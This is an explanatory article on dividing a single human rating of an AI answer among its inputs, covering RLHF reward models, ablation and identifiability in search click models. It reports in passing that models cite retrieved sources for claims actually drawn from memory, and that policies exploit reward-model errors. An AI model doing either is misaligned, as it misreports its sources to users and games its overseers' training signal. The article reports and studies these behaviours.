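# Attributing human approval of a whole output to the inputs an AI system used

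## One rating, many inputs: the problem and its terms

An AI assistant often draws on several sources to write one answer, but users mostly rate only the answer as a whole. Suppose a user asks what it costs to send a 12-kilogram parcel from Germany to Norway. The assistant retrieves three documents: a carrier's price list, a forum thread that repeats the carrier's price, and a guide to Norwegian customs. It then calls a currency converter and writes a short answer with a table of prices. The user clicks thumbs-up. The company behind the assistant would like to use this rating to learn, for example, whether the assistant should look for price lists more often and whether the forum thread was worth reading. To do that, it has to judge each of the four inputs separately, but the thumbs-up doesn't show how much credit each one deserves.

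The click is an *output-level rating*, a single human judgment on a whole answer or completed task. The three documents and the converter's result are *inputs*. A stored memory of the user's address or a standing instruction from the company would also be inputs. An input's *credit* is the share of the rating assigned to it. Any method of assigning credit relies on an *attribution assumption*, a belief about how inputs combine to produce a rating. The crudest method gives the same credit to every input behind a well-rated answer, including a customs guide that may have had no effect on it.

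### Reliance and approval

A thumbs-up reflects both which inputs shaped the system's answer and which features of the answer the person approved of, without separating the two. *Reliance* on an input is how much the answer would have changed if that input had been absent or different.

A natural definition of an input's credit is the expected rating with the input minus the expected rating without it. The input can affect the rating only through the answer, so its credit is zero unless it changes the answer in a way the user cares about. For example, the assistant may have taken a price from a price list, but the user approved the answer because of its tidy table and would have approved it with any plausible price. The price list then changed the answer but not the rating, so its credit is zero. Its credit is also zero if the user cared about the price but the assistant produced it from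 what it had learned in training, even if the answer cites the list.

That last case occurs in practice. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false variant and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from memory if it kept the original. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, small by current standards, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as to claims that did come from the passages. The share from memory depends on how far the false value is from the original. For one model it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

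Researchers call this kind of test *ablation*. They remove or replace an input and measure what changes. Ablation can mislead when several inputs contain the same information. In the parcel example, the price list and the forum thread state the same price, so each looks unnecessary because the answer survives without it, but deleting both may change the answer. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect on long documents where, for example, a sentence restates a number from a chart. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in more than one place. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers survived when the researchers masked the location listed as the official source, but failed when they masked every copy they had found. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the problem with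 ablation does not depend on them. Masking one passage shows whether the answer needs that passage, and masking every copy shows whether it depends on the fact, but neither test shows which copy the model used.

Ai (2027), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, points out that an experimenter can repeat a task with the same model and a different memory, a comparison that is hard to make with a person who has already done the task. But when the experiment measures human approval, someone has to rate the new answer too.

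People reward several qualities at once when they choose between answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed more than 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Another language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered more than anything else, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. With everything else equal, an answer scored 7 beats one scored 3 in 73% of votes, while a perfect answer beats one scored 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of votes. So a document that turns a mostly right answer into a fully right one may affect the vote less than whatever made the answer long.

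### From votes to a trained model

Companies collect ratings partly in order to train on them, and some now train agents directly on users' reactions. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey from a statistician's point of view. It usually starts from pairwise votes. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the developer uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry formula:

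P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning the vote. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

The developer then uses the scores to train the *policy*, the model that writes the answers. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Without this penalty, the policy tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

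The formula has no term for the documents the system used, such as a price list or a forum thread. The reward model scores a prompt and an answer, and in the basic set-up the documents affect the score only through the text they helped produce. A good score then reinforces the whole answer.

The difficulty grows when an agent takes many steps. A *run* is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, observations and final output. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a run were responsible for the result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on this problem. Several common training methods give every token in a run the same credit, so a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run.

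Much of this research uses *outcome rewards* that a program computes without a human rater, for example by checking whether a final answer is correct. Human ratings pose the same problem of spreading one number over many steps. An automatic check removes most of the uncertainty about approval because the developer wrote down the criterion, whereas a thumbs-up leaves the user's criterion unstated.

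### When more ratings do not help

A large company can sometimes solve this problem by averaging over many ratings. If the assistant includes the forum thread in a random half of its answers, the company will eventually be able to measure the thread's average effect by comparing the ratings of the two halves.

But suppose the assistant always retrieves the price list and the forum thread together, so every rated answer has both or neither. If the price list adds *a* points to an answer's score and the thread adds *b*, we can estimate only the sum *a* + *b* from the ratings. A sum of 2 fits *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, but it fits 1 and 1 equally well, as it does 5 and −3, in which case the thread lowers the score. More such ratings would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they wouldn't help us determine *a* and *b* separately.

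A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it uniquely, perhaps up to a stated shift or scale. Here only the sum is identifiable, not how it is split among the inputs. The same limit applies to reward models in general. As Liu and colleagues explain, votes depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect on them, and they can determine only those features of an answer that differ between the two answers being compared.

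The obvious remedy, showing one document without the other, helps a great deal but does not remove the need for an attribution assumption. Suppose 50% of users approve of the answer with neither document, and 70% approve with the price list alone, with the thread alone, or with both. The company then has the approval rate for every combination, but each document's credit still depends on the rule used to assign it. Removing either document from the pair leaves approval at 70%, so a rule that credits each document with the drop caused by its removal gives both zero. Whichever document is added first raises approval by 20 percentage points, so a rule that credits documents in the order they are added gives the first one everything. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing joint gains, gives each document 10 points. That split seems fair, but fairness is a reason for choosing the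 rule that the ratings alone cannot provide.

Features that tend to occur together cause trouble even when the pairing isn't perfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) showed this with reward models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They used answers with separate marks for truthfulness and for following instructions, and varied the correlation between the two marks in the training data. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset they drew from, the reward model picked the preferred answer 67.8% of the time on new examples with the same correlation, but only 59.7% of the time on examples where the correlation was negative. Unlimited data would in principle solve the problem here, but real datasets are finite.

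Real votes show the same overlap. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. When they analyzed each formatting feature separately, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning, and the same lead in headers with 22% higher odds. When they analyzed bold text, headers, lists, emoji and code blocks together, those figures fell to 19% and 9%. The researchers warn against reading either set of numbers as a feature's own contribution.

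Another obstacle is *confounding*, where something else creates a link between an input and the rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon. If an assistant retrieves journal articles for the experts' questions and the experts click thumbs-up, the articles become associated with high ratings. A company that took this association at face value would start giving journal articles to people with simple questions, such as whether they can take two painkillers at once. Task difficulty can have the opposite effect. If an assistant consults more documents on hard questions, and hard questions leave more users unhappy, then reading documents will look harmful.

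Confounding can hide even whether a step helped or hurt, as Zhang proves with a small example. Suppose an agent calls a tool whenever some unrecorded condition holds, which is half the time, and every run succeeds. The runs that used the tool might have failed without it, while the others would have succeeded either way. The tool's average effect on success would then be plus one half. Or the runs that used the tool might have succeeded anyway, while the others would have failed with it, making its average effect minus one half. The log of text, actions and results is identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires restoring the situation just before the call and trying both options, or having good grounds for treating the agent's choice as if it were random.

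### Feedback that search engines used to get

Search companies had an easier version of this problem for decades. A traditional search engine shows a list of links and records which ones a user clicks and how long the user stays on each page. This gives the company feedback on individual documents, which it can use to improve the ranking. Clicks are biased because people favor links at the top, but researchers have proved that the effects of relevance and position on clicks can be separated under certain conditions.

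AI search gives users a written answer instead of a list of results. The system breaks the question into sub-queries, retrieves passages for each, and writes a text. Users can do little more than like or dislike that text. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *NExT-Search* that this change broke the feedback loop that search engines relied on to improve. A dislike might come from a badly chosen sub-query, a poor document or a mistake in the writing, and the search company cannot tell which.

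They propose collecting feedback at every stage. In what they call User Debug Mode, the user can inspect the process and correct it. Their example is a request to plan a trip to SIGIR 2025, an academic conference. The system proposes four sub-queries. The user deletes the one about sightseeing, adds one about registration, and moves the one about the conference's date and location ahead of the one about flights. Among the retrieved documents, the user removes the 2023 proceedings and ranks the official announcement above a news article. Finally, the user corrects the dates in the answer. Each correction becomes a training example for the stage where it was made, with the user's version as the good example and the original as the bad one.

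This would be much more informative than a thumbs-up, though a user who marks a document as relevant is judging the document, not whether the answer relied on it. It is more promising that the system reruns all later stages after each correction. If the user rated the first answer, struck out the forum thread, and then rated the new answer, the company would have a small ablation with a human rating of each version. The user would hardly choose what to strike out at random, though, and Dai and colleagues do not propose using the reruns this way. They also have not built or tested the system.

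The main practical weakness is that few people will do the work of editing sub-queries and sorting documents. It takes far more effort than clicking a rating or writing praise, and users rarely do even those. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using Google's internal coding assistant, and found that they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often just leave. Dai and colleagues expect reluctance, and suggest a marketplace where users could sell their corrected search processes to others. That might produce more feedback, but it would come from people who debug searches for money, and their preferences may differ from those of ordinary users.

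Shadow User Mode is for everyone else. A software agent builds a profile from the user's past behavior, suggests corrections at each stage, and asks the user to confirm them. As its suggestions improve, the user can leave more of the job to it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's feedback may be noisy, but random errors tend to cancel out over many searches, so they are less worrying than consistent ones. When the agent strikes out the forum thread, it is guessing what the real user would have thought of it, which is another attribution assumption. If that guess is wrong in a consistent direction, every additional search will train the system on the same mistake.

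## Search clicks: separating relevance from position

A click on a search result concerns a single document, but it depends on both whether the user notices the link and whether they want what it offers. A document may get few clicks because it is poor or because it appears where hardly anyone looks. A search company therefore has to work out how much of the click rate is due to the document and how much is due to its position. This is a small version of dividing a rating among inputs, and researchers have proved which data make it possible.

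### The examination hypothesis

The usual attribution assumption for clicks is the *examination hypothesis*. Users click a document when they look at it and find it relevant, and the two probabilities multiply:

P(click) = r(x) × o(t)

Here *x* is a document paired with a query, and *r(x)*, its relevance, is the probability that a user who looks at the document wants it. The document's position is *t*, and *o(t)* is the probability that a user looks there. If half of users look at rank 3, and 60% of those who look at a document want it, 30% of users click it at that rank.

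The formula is useful because it assumes that a document's relevance does not depend on its position, and that the chance a user looks at a position does not depend on the document shown there. Without these assumptions, any set of click rates would be compatible with any opinion about which documents are relevant.

In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) credit the examination hypothesis to a 2007 paper by Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno on predicting clicks for new ads, and a 2008 paper by Craswell and colleagues comparing models of position bias. Click models of that period usually estimated a document's relevance by pooling many searches for the same query, which doesn't work well when people search their own files, because those queries rarely repeat. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) avoided this problem in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased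 Feedback*, which was presented at a conference in 2017 and turned the field toward what is now called unbiased learning to rank. They used the examination hypothesis only to estimate the probability that users look at each rank, then trained a ranking system on individual clicks, weighting each click by one divided by the probability for its rank.

Suppose users look at rank 10 in one search out of ten. A document there that every user would want gets clicked only in those searches, but each click counts as ten, so on average its total is the same as if everyone had looked. In simulations, this weighted method kept improving as clicks accumulated, while a method that counted every click equally hardly improved, because extra clicks don't reduce a bias that they all share.

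### Showing one document in two places

Calculating the weights requires knowing how often users look at each rank, and ordinary click logs may not contain that information. Suppose users click document A 40% of the time at rank 1 and document B 20% of the time at rank 2. B may be half as relevant as A, with users looking at both ranks equally often, or the two may be equally relevant, with users looking at rank 2 half as often. More searches with the same order would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same percentages.

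Now the company shows A at rank 2, and users click it 20% of the time. A's relevance hasn't changed, so the drop from 40% must come from its position. Users must therefore look at rank 2 half as often as at rank 1. B gets the same 20% at the same rank, so A and B are equally relevant. If A had kept its 40%, position would have made no difference, and B would be half as relevant as A. If A had fallen to 30%, users would look at rank 2 three-quarters as often as at rank 1, and B would be two-thirds as relevant as A.

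The swap shows the documents' relative relevance but not the absolute values. If users always look at rank 1, A's relevance is 0.4, and if they look there half the time, it is 0.8. Doubling every relevance and halving every probability that users look leaves all click rates unchanged, so more swaps can't determine the overall scale. This doesn't affect ranking, because a search engine only has to put the better document first, but it would matter to a company that wanted to know whether either document was any good.

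Joachims and colleagues ran such an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top document for each search with the one at a random rank among the first 21. They then compared how often users clicked the formerly top document at its new rank and at rank 1. Queries didn't have to repeat, because random swaps keep the relevance of these documents equal, on average, across ranks. Users looked at the lowest ranks about 12% as often as at rank 1, so a click there was given roughly eight times as much weight. A ranking system trained with these weights on 21 days of ordinary clicks significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned one in a live comparison. The swaps worsened many users' results for a week by moving the best match down and putting a worse one at the top.

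### Eight click rates that fit two stories

Some swaps do not help separate relevance from position. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives a small example with four documents and two rankings. Each cell gives the share of users who click the document.

| Rank | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 90% | B: 80% |
| 2 | B: 64% | A: 72% |
| 3 | C: 40% | D: 20% |
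| 4 | D: 5% | C: 10% |

We set the scale by assuming that users always look at rank 1. A's relevance is then 0.9 and B's is 0.8. Both documents lose a fifth of their clicks when they move down to rank 2, so users look there 80% of the time.

C and D have also traded places. C gets twice as many clicks as D at either rank, so it is twice as relevant, and both documents get four times as many clicks at rank 3 as at rank 4. But this doesn't show how C compares with A, because all eight click rates fit exactly whether users look at rank 3 40% or 80% of the time. At 40%, everyone who sees C wants it, and it is the best of the four documents. At 80%, C's relevance is 0.5, and it belongs in third place.

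These are true probabilities, not estimates from a sample, so more data of the same kind could not decide between the stories. Every document in the example appeared at two ranks, but that wasn't enough to separate relevance from position. The data would also need a ranking that puts C or D at rank 1 or 2. The price list and the forum thread left the same kind of gap because they always appeared together.

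### Which swaps are enough

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, found the general rule behind this example. Their *identifiability graph* has a dot for each position and a line between two dots if at least one document has appeared in both positions for the same query. They proved that click data determine relevance up to scale if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from every dot to every other.

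The proof is short. Let *r* and *o* be the true values, and let *r′* and *o′* be a rival set of values that produces the same click rates. Then for every document *x* that appeared in a position *t*:

r(x) × o(t) = r′(x) × o′(t)

Dividing both sides by r′(x) × o(t) gives:

r(x) / r′(x) = o′(t) / o(t)

The left side depends only on the document, and the right side depends only on the position. If document *x* appeared in positions *s* and *t*, both positions' ratios equal *x*'s ratio, so they equal each other. Any two positions joined by a line in the graph therefore have the same ratio. If the graph is connected, a chain of lines links every pair of positions, so all positions have the same ratio. Every document appeared in some position, so every document has that ratio too. So the rival relevance values differ from the true ones only by a constant factor, which is the harmless ambiguity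 of scale.

For the other direction, suppose the graph is not connected. Its positions then fall into two groups with no line between them, so no document has appeared in both groups. Suppose we then halve the true relevance of every document in the second group and double the true probability that a user looks at each position in that group. All click rates stay the same, since each one is the product of the relevance and the probability of a look. But the documents in the second group now look half as good compared with those in the first, so the clicks are compatible with two different orderings. Any other factor that keeps the probabilities at or below 1 would also work.

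In Oosterhuis's example, one line joins ranks 1 and 2 and another joins ranks 3 and 4, but no line joins the two pairs. A company needs only nine lines to connect ten ranks, as the theorem requires, and each line can come from a different query because, under the hypothesis, a rank is equally visible for all queries. Ordinary logs sometimes already contain enough lines, for instance because the engine changed its ranking between two searches for the same thing.

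### More causes, more gaps

Whether users look at a result depends on its position, but also on whether it has a picture or a large box and whether they are using a phone. Researchers have therefore made the *t* in the formula more detailed, and they call each thing that goes into it a *bias factor*. Every combination of factors becomes a separate dot in the graph, though, and the data have to link all the dots. In an example from Hager and colleagues, five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations. Each additional factor multiplies that number.

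Chen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every displayed document has a unique combination. A model could then give all documents a relevance of 1 and explain every difference in clicks by how visible each document was. It would predict clicks perfectly but be useless for ranking.

They also checked TianGong-ST, a large public dataset of real web search sessions. Counting each combination of position and result type separately gave a graph of 20,704 dots in 2,900 disconnected pieces. The dataset labels result types with a two-part code. Keeping only the first part left 1,106 pieces, and keeping only the second left 87. With position alone, the graph was connected. Some queries repeat with their documents in a different order, and the researchers suspect the search engine was moving results around on purpose.

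The damage can be smaller than the number of pieces suggests, because comparisons within a piece remain valid. In a simulation based on data from Yahoo, Chen and colleagues added 5,000 artificial types of context and got 28,958 pieces, but the largest contained almost a third of the dots. A similar simulation with data from the Italian search engine Istella came out much worse, with 47,976 pieces, the largest holding 101 of nearly 49,000 dots. Far fewer types were enough to break the graph, about 200 for Yahoo and 20 for Istella.

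A more detailed account of what users notice may well be more accurate, but it also requires more varied data. If a company adds factors without adding variation, it may no longer be able to compare its documents.

### Two repairs and what they cost

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to reconnect a graph. The first, *node intervention*, adds the missing lines by experiment. The company shows a document from one piece in a position that belongs to another until it has enough clicks to estimate the new click rate. A graph with *K* pieces needs only *K* − 1 such moves, while earlier methods swapped documents at random across all queries.

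The choice of document affects how long this takes. For a document with relevance *r* and two positions with probabilities *o₁* and *o₂*, the number of displays needed for a given precision is proportional to:

1 / (r × o₁) + 1 / (r × o₂) − 2

A document that users click 40% of the time in one position and 20% in the other has a weight of 5.5. With click rates of 5% and 2%, the weight is 68, so the company would need about twelve times as many displays. The algorithm picks the set of moves that connects all the pieces with the lowest total weight. This requires rough estimates of relevance and visibility, which can come from a model trained on the biased clicks.

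Node intervention still requires showing some users a worse page. It is also impossible for some bias factors, because a company cannot move a document from a phone user's search into a desktop user's.

*Node merging* needs no new data. It takes two similar positions from different pieces and treats them as equally visible. In Oosterhuis's example, the natural choice is to merge ranks 2 and 3. This assumes that users look at rank 3 as often as rank 2, which is 80% of the time, and gives C a relevance of 0.5. If users look at rank 3 only half the time, C's true relevance is 0.8, the same as B's, but the merged model will rank C well below B. The error grows with the difference in visibility between the merged positions and can add up along a chain of merges.

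Chen and colleagues tested both repairs on simulated clicks whose graph had two pieces. They used three standard training methods and measured the correlation between estimated and true relevance, averaged over ten runs:

| Training method | Original data | Node intervention | Node merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Regression-EM | 0.580 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| Two-Tower | 0.830 | 1.000 | 0.975 |

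Ignoring position gave a correlation of 0.521. On the original data, all three methods predicted click rates almost perfectly, yet their relevance estimates differed from one another and from the true values. The good fit to the clicks therefore did not reveal these errors.

Merging helped much less in the Yahoo and Istella simulations with 5,000 types of context, where the researchers could not use node intervention. It raised the correlation for DLA from 0.750 to 0.771 on Yahoo and from 0.764 to 0.772 on Istella. Making no correction for bias gave 0.765 and 0.764, so DLA with merging did better by less than 0.01. Merging guarantees a unique answer, but its accuracy depends on the guess that two positions are alike. Like the Shapley value, merging determines the split using an assumption that does not come from the data.

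A model could also estimate the uncertainty in its results. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, note that many values can usually explain the same clicks. Their model learns a range of plausible values for each rank and each document instead of a single number. In simulations with five ranks, the best version's ranges were centered close to each rank's true visibility, while a conventional model's estimates for the top three ranks were too low.

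These ranges don't reliably provide the missing warning. The researchers show that their training objective is highest when each range shrinks to a single best-fitting value. If several values fit equally well, the model can settle on any of them and look certain. They suggest stopping training early and adding a bonus for wide ranges, and they describe the result as a useful proxy for uncertainty, not an exact measure.

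### Adding instead of multiplying

Many companies use a variant of the formula that adds the two effects. Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube have all described versions of it. In these *two-tower models*, one neural network scores the document's relevance and another scores its position and other bias factors. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a click probability. In the simplest case, which Hager and colleagues analyze, position is the only bias factor:

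P(click) = σ(θₖ + γ_qd), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here θₖ is the effect of rank *k*, and γ_qd is the relevance of document *d* for query *q*. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula for votes. A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and a sum of −1.39 gives 20%. After training, the company drops the position network and ranks documents by relevance alone.

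The ambiguity of scale now becomes an ambiguity of shift. Adding 1 to every rank effect and subtracting 1 from every relevance score leaves every sum, and therefore every click rate, unchanged. Modelers usually remove this ambiguity by setting the effect of rank 1 to zero.

Chen and colleagues' argument carries over with differences in place of ratios. If a rival set of scores raises the effect of rank *k* by Δₖ, it must lower the relevance of every document shown at that rank by the same amount. A document that has appeared at ranks 1 and 2 can have only one relevance score, so Δ₁ must equal Δ₂. If the graph is connected, all ranks share one shift, and the convention for rank 1 removes it. Otherwise, each connected piece can have its own shift.

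The additive formula also implies that A and B are equally relevant, because A's click rate at rank 2 equals B's. But the two formulas disagree in the variant where A fell to 30% at rank 2. The multiplicative formula predicts that users would click B 26.7% of the time at rank 1, while the additive formula predicts 28%. The company could check by showing B at rank 1, though it would take thousands of displays to detect such a small gap. Until someone checks, the choice of formula is part of the attribution assumption.

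### Similar documents in place of the same one

The links between positions described so far require the same document to appear in both. Hager and colleagues proved that similar documents can also link positions, provided that the model computes relevance from a document's features, such as how often the query's words appear in it. If one document appears only at rank 1 and a very similar one only at rank 2, a model that scores similar documents similarly must attribute most of the difference in their clicks to position.

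To make this exact, they assume that the relevance function cannot change too fast. A function has a *Lipschitz constant L* if its value never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. Let *x₁* be the features of a document at rank *k*, and *x₂* those of a document at rank *m*. Suppose two relevance functions, *r* and *r′*, both fit the clicks. As before, they can differ only by a shift that depends on the rank:

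r(x₁) − r′(x₁) = Δₖ and r(x₂) − r′(x₂) = Δₘ

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

Δₖ − Δₘ = [r(x₁) − r(x₂)] − [r′(x₁) − r′(x₂)]

Neither bracket can be larger in size than *L* times the distance between *x₁* and *x₂*. It follows that:

|Δₖ − Δₘ| ≤ 2L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If the two documents had identical features, the shifts would have to be equal, just as with a real swap. If the features are close, the shifts are nearly equal, and the model is approximately identifiable. The remaining errors can add up along a chain of ranks.

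How tight the bound is depends on both *L* and the distance. With *L* = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the two shifts can differ by at most 0.2, about enough to turn a 50% click rate into 55%. With *L* = 20 and the same distance, they can differ by as much as 4, enough to turn 12% into 88%. A very flexible neural network is like the second case. Although it is continuous, it can give two nearly identical documents very different scores, so their similarity no longer limits how the model divides the credit.

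Adding features causes trouble because it increases the distance between documents. If two documents differ by 0.1 on every feature, the distance between them is 0.2 with four features and 1.0 with a hundred. With enough features, every document is unique, so the documents at rank 1 have no close counterparts at rank 2. Hager and colleagues therefore advise companies without swapped data to use fewer features and simpler networks. They acknowledge that a model that is too simple will misdescribe what users do, which causes its own biases even when the data identify the model.

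They tested the theory with a million simulated search sessions based on data from Microsoft's Bing. When the simulated engine always used the same ranking, a model with a separate relevance score for each document failed to recover the effect of position, but it succeeded once some sessions had random rankings. Two models that computed relevance from 136 features, one linear and one a small neural network, recovered the effect even when the ranking never changed. This suggests that describing documents in detail does not always prevent recovery. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the models assumed, and their preferences were a simple function of those same features plus a little noise. Real documents can differ in ways that no feature records, and the model may then mistake a difference in quality for an effect of position.

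### When users do not follow the formula

All these results rely on the examination hypothesis, which says that position affects only whether users look. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) tested this with eye tracking on carousels, the rows of items that streaming services display. Because the rows were in random order, items in the same column should have been equally likely to be clicked once a user had looked at them, whichever row they were in. In at least one column they were not, so the study rejects the hypothesis for its data. This result is about carousels, but a similar worry applies to lists of links, where users may click a top result partly because they trust the search engine to put good results first.

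Researchers correct for trust by adding a term to the formula. If 10% of users click whatever is at rank 1, and the chance of a click rises from 10% in proportion to relevance, the company can subtract the 10% and rescale the rest. Oosterhuis proved a limit on methods that, like the weighting of Joachims and colleagues, convert each click or lack of one into a number and average the results. If the company doesn't control how the engine ranked its documents, such a method can guarantee the right answer only when the probability of a click rises linearly with relevance, as in this example.

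Competition between documents breaks that rule. Suppose users read the whole page and then choose one document, and each document's chance of being chosen equals its share of the page's total relevance. If the other documents' relevance adds up to 0.01, a document with a relevance of 0.01 gets half the clicks and one with a relevance of 0.1 gets 91%, so a tenfold difference in relevance less than doubles the click rate. Averaging corrected clicks cannot reverse this effect. A model of how users choose among all the documents on the page might, but Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that fitting such a model recovers the true relevance.

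## Click models trained on a good ranker's logs

A search company usually trains its next ranking model on users' clicks on its current ranker's results. Researchers call the current ranker the *logging policy* because it decides which documents appear in the logs and where. Several research groups found that two-tower models, which score relevance and position separately and add the scores, rank documents worse when they are trained on clicks from a better logging policy. If this holds in practice, each improvement to a search engine's ranker makes the next improvement harder.

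### Confounding or missing swaps

*Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to confounding. A good ranker puts relevant documents at the top, so a document's position correlates with its relevance. The network that should score only position can then also learn part of the relevance, which is lost when the company discards that network after training. Correcting for this effect significantly increased users' clicks in a four-week live test on a web store.

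Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, worked out the direction of the error. Under a good ranker, rank 1 gets many clicks partly because the documents there are relevant. A method that learns the effect of position from these clicks will overestimate how often users look at rank 1. The usual estimate for rank *k* averages over the documents *x* that actually appeared there:

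P(look | k) = Σₓ P(look | x, k) × P(x | k)

Luo and colleagues replace P(x | k) with P(x), the share of each kind of document in the data as a whole:

P(look | do(k)) = Σₓ P(look | x, k) × P(x)

The "do" means that we imagine setting the rank ourselves instead of letting the ranker choose it. In simulations on Yahoo data that regularly updated the ranker, this correction raised a standard method's nDCG from 0.750 to 0.768, compared with 0.723 for training on raw clicks. nDCG measures ranking quality, with more weight on the top results, and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

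Hager and colleagues find confounding an unsatisfactory explanation, because a two-tower model already takes both position and document features into account. If the features capture relevance, the model should be able to separate the two effects by comparing similar documents at different ranks. They then considered failed identifiability, since the simulations behind the confounding explanation never changed the order of a query's documents and so had none of the swaps that connect the ranks. But ranks are either connected or not, so this can't explain why the models got worse gradually as the logging policy improved.

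### When the logging policy makes no difference

Their answer depends on whether the model can describe users correctly. Let π(d, k | q) be the *propensity*, the probability that the logging policy shows document *d* at rank *k* for query *q*. Let ε(q, d, k) be the model's error for that display, meaning the true click probability minus the predicted one. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit. If the model has a separate relevance score for each document, two conditions then hold with unlimited data:

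For every query and document: Σₖ π(d, k | q) × ε(q, d, k) = 0

For every rank: Σ_q P(q) Σ_d π(d, k | q) × ε(q, d, k) = 0

Here P(q) is the share of searches with query *q*. The model may predict too many clicks for some displays and too few for others, but the errors, weighted by how often each display occurred, must cancel out for each document across ranks and for each rank across documents.

If the model can match every true click probability, training brings every error to zero, since that gives the best possible fit. The propensities then no longer matter, because they only weight errors that are all zero. If the model is also identifiable, only one set of scores produces zero errors, so logs from a good ranker lead to the same scores as logs from a bad one. This is Lemma 5.1 in the paper. With limited data, the logging policy can still affect how precise the estimates are.

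### When the model is missing something

Lemma 5.2 covers a model that cannot match the true probabilities. Training can only balance such a model's errors against one another, using the propensities as weights. If the errors are related to where the logging policy places documents, this balancing moves the scores away from their true values, even if the model is identifiable.

Suppose every search returns one official and one unofficial page, and the logging policy has a rule that favors official pages. The new model's features do not record which pages are official, so it gives both the same relevance score. At rank 1, users click an official page 50% of the time and an unofficial one 20% of the time. Moving a page to rank 2 halves the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click), so the click rates there are 33.3% for official pages and 11.1% for unofficial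 ones.

If the official page comes first in 90% of searches, the average click rate is 47% at rank 1 and 13.3% at rank 2. The model cannot match the four rates behind these averages, so it matches the averages instead. At rank 1, its prediction is 3 percentage points too low for official pages and 27 points too high for unofficial ones. Official pages appear there nine times as often, so the errors cancel out (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = 0). The same happens at rank 2, so the condition for each rank holds. Because the two pages share one relevance score, the condition for each document only requires their errors to cancel out when added together, and they do. Training therefore stops at these scores, although the model estimates that moving a page from rank 1 to rank 2 reduces its odds of a click to 17% of what they were, when the true figure is 50%.

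| Official page first | Clicks at rank 1 | Clicks at rank 2 | Estimated share of the odds left at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of searches | 35% | 22.2% | 53% |
| 90% of searches | 47% | 13.3% | 17% |
| 100% of searches | 50% | 11.1% | 12.5% |

Even a random order gives 53% instead of 50%, because one relevance score cannot describe two kinds of page exactly. The logging policy turns this small error into a large one. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*, in which a model attributes the effect of an unobserved variable to a variable correlated with it, in this case position.

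The mistake also affects the model's predictions for other pages. Suppose a rare third kind of page, identifiable from its features, appears only at rank 2, where 11.1% of users click it. Its true click rate at rank 1 would be 20%, but with the estimate from the 90% row, the model predicts 42% because it overcorrects for the low position.

In the last row of the table, where the official page always comes first, the model predicts both recorded click rates exactly, but its estimate of the position effect is the worst of the three.

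### Three ways to get the model wrong

Hager and colleagues tested these claims in their simulations with MSLR30K, a dataset from Bing. They varied the quality of the logging policy from the best ranking they could train, through a random one, to the reverse of the best. They also varied how often the simulated engine showed a random order instead of its usual one. Because they had set the true effect of each rank themselves, they could check the estimates against it.

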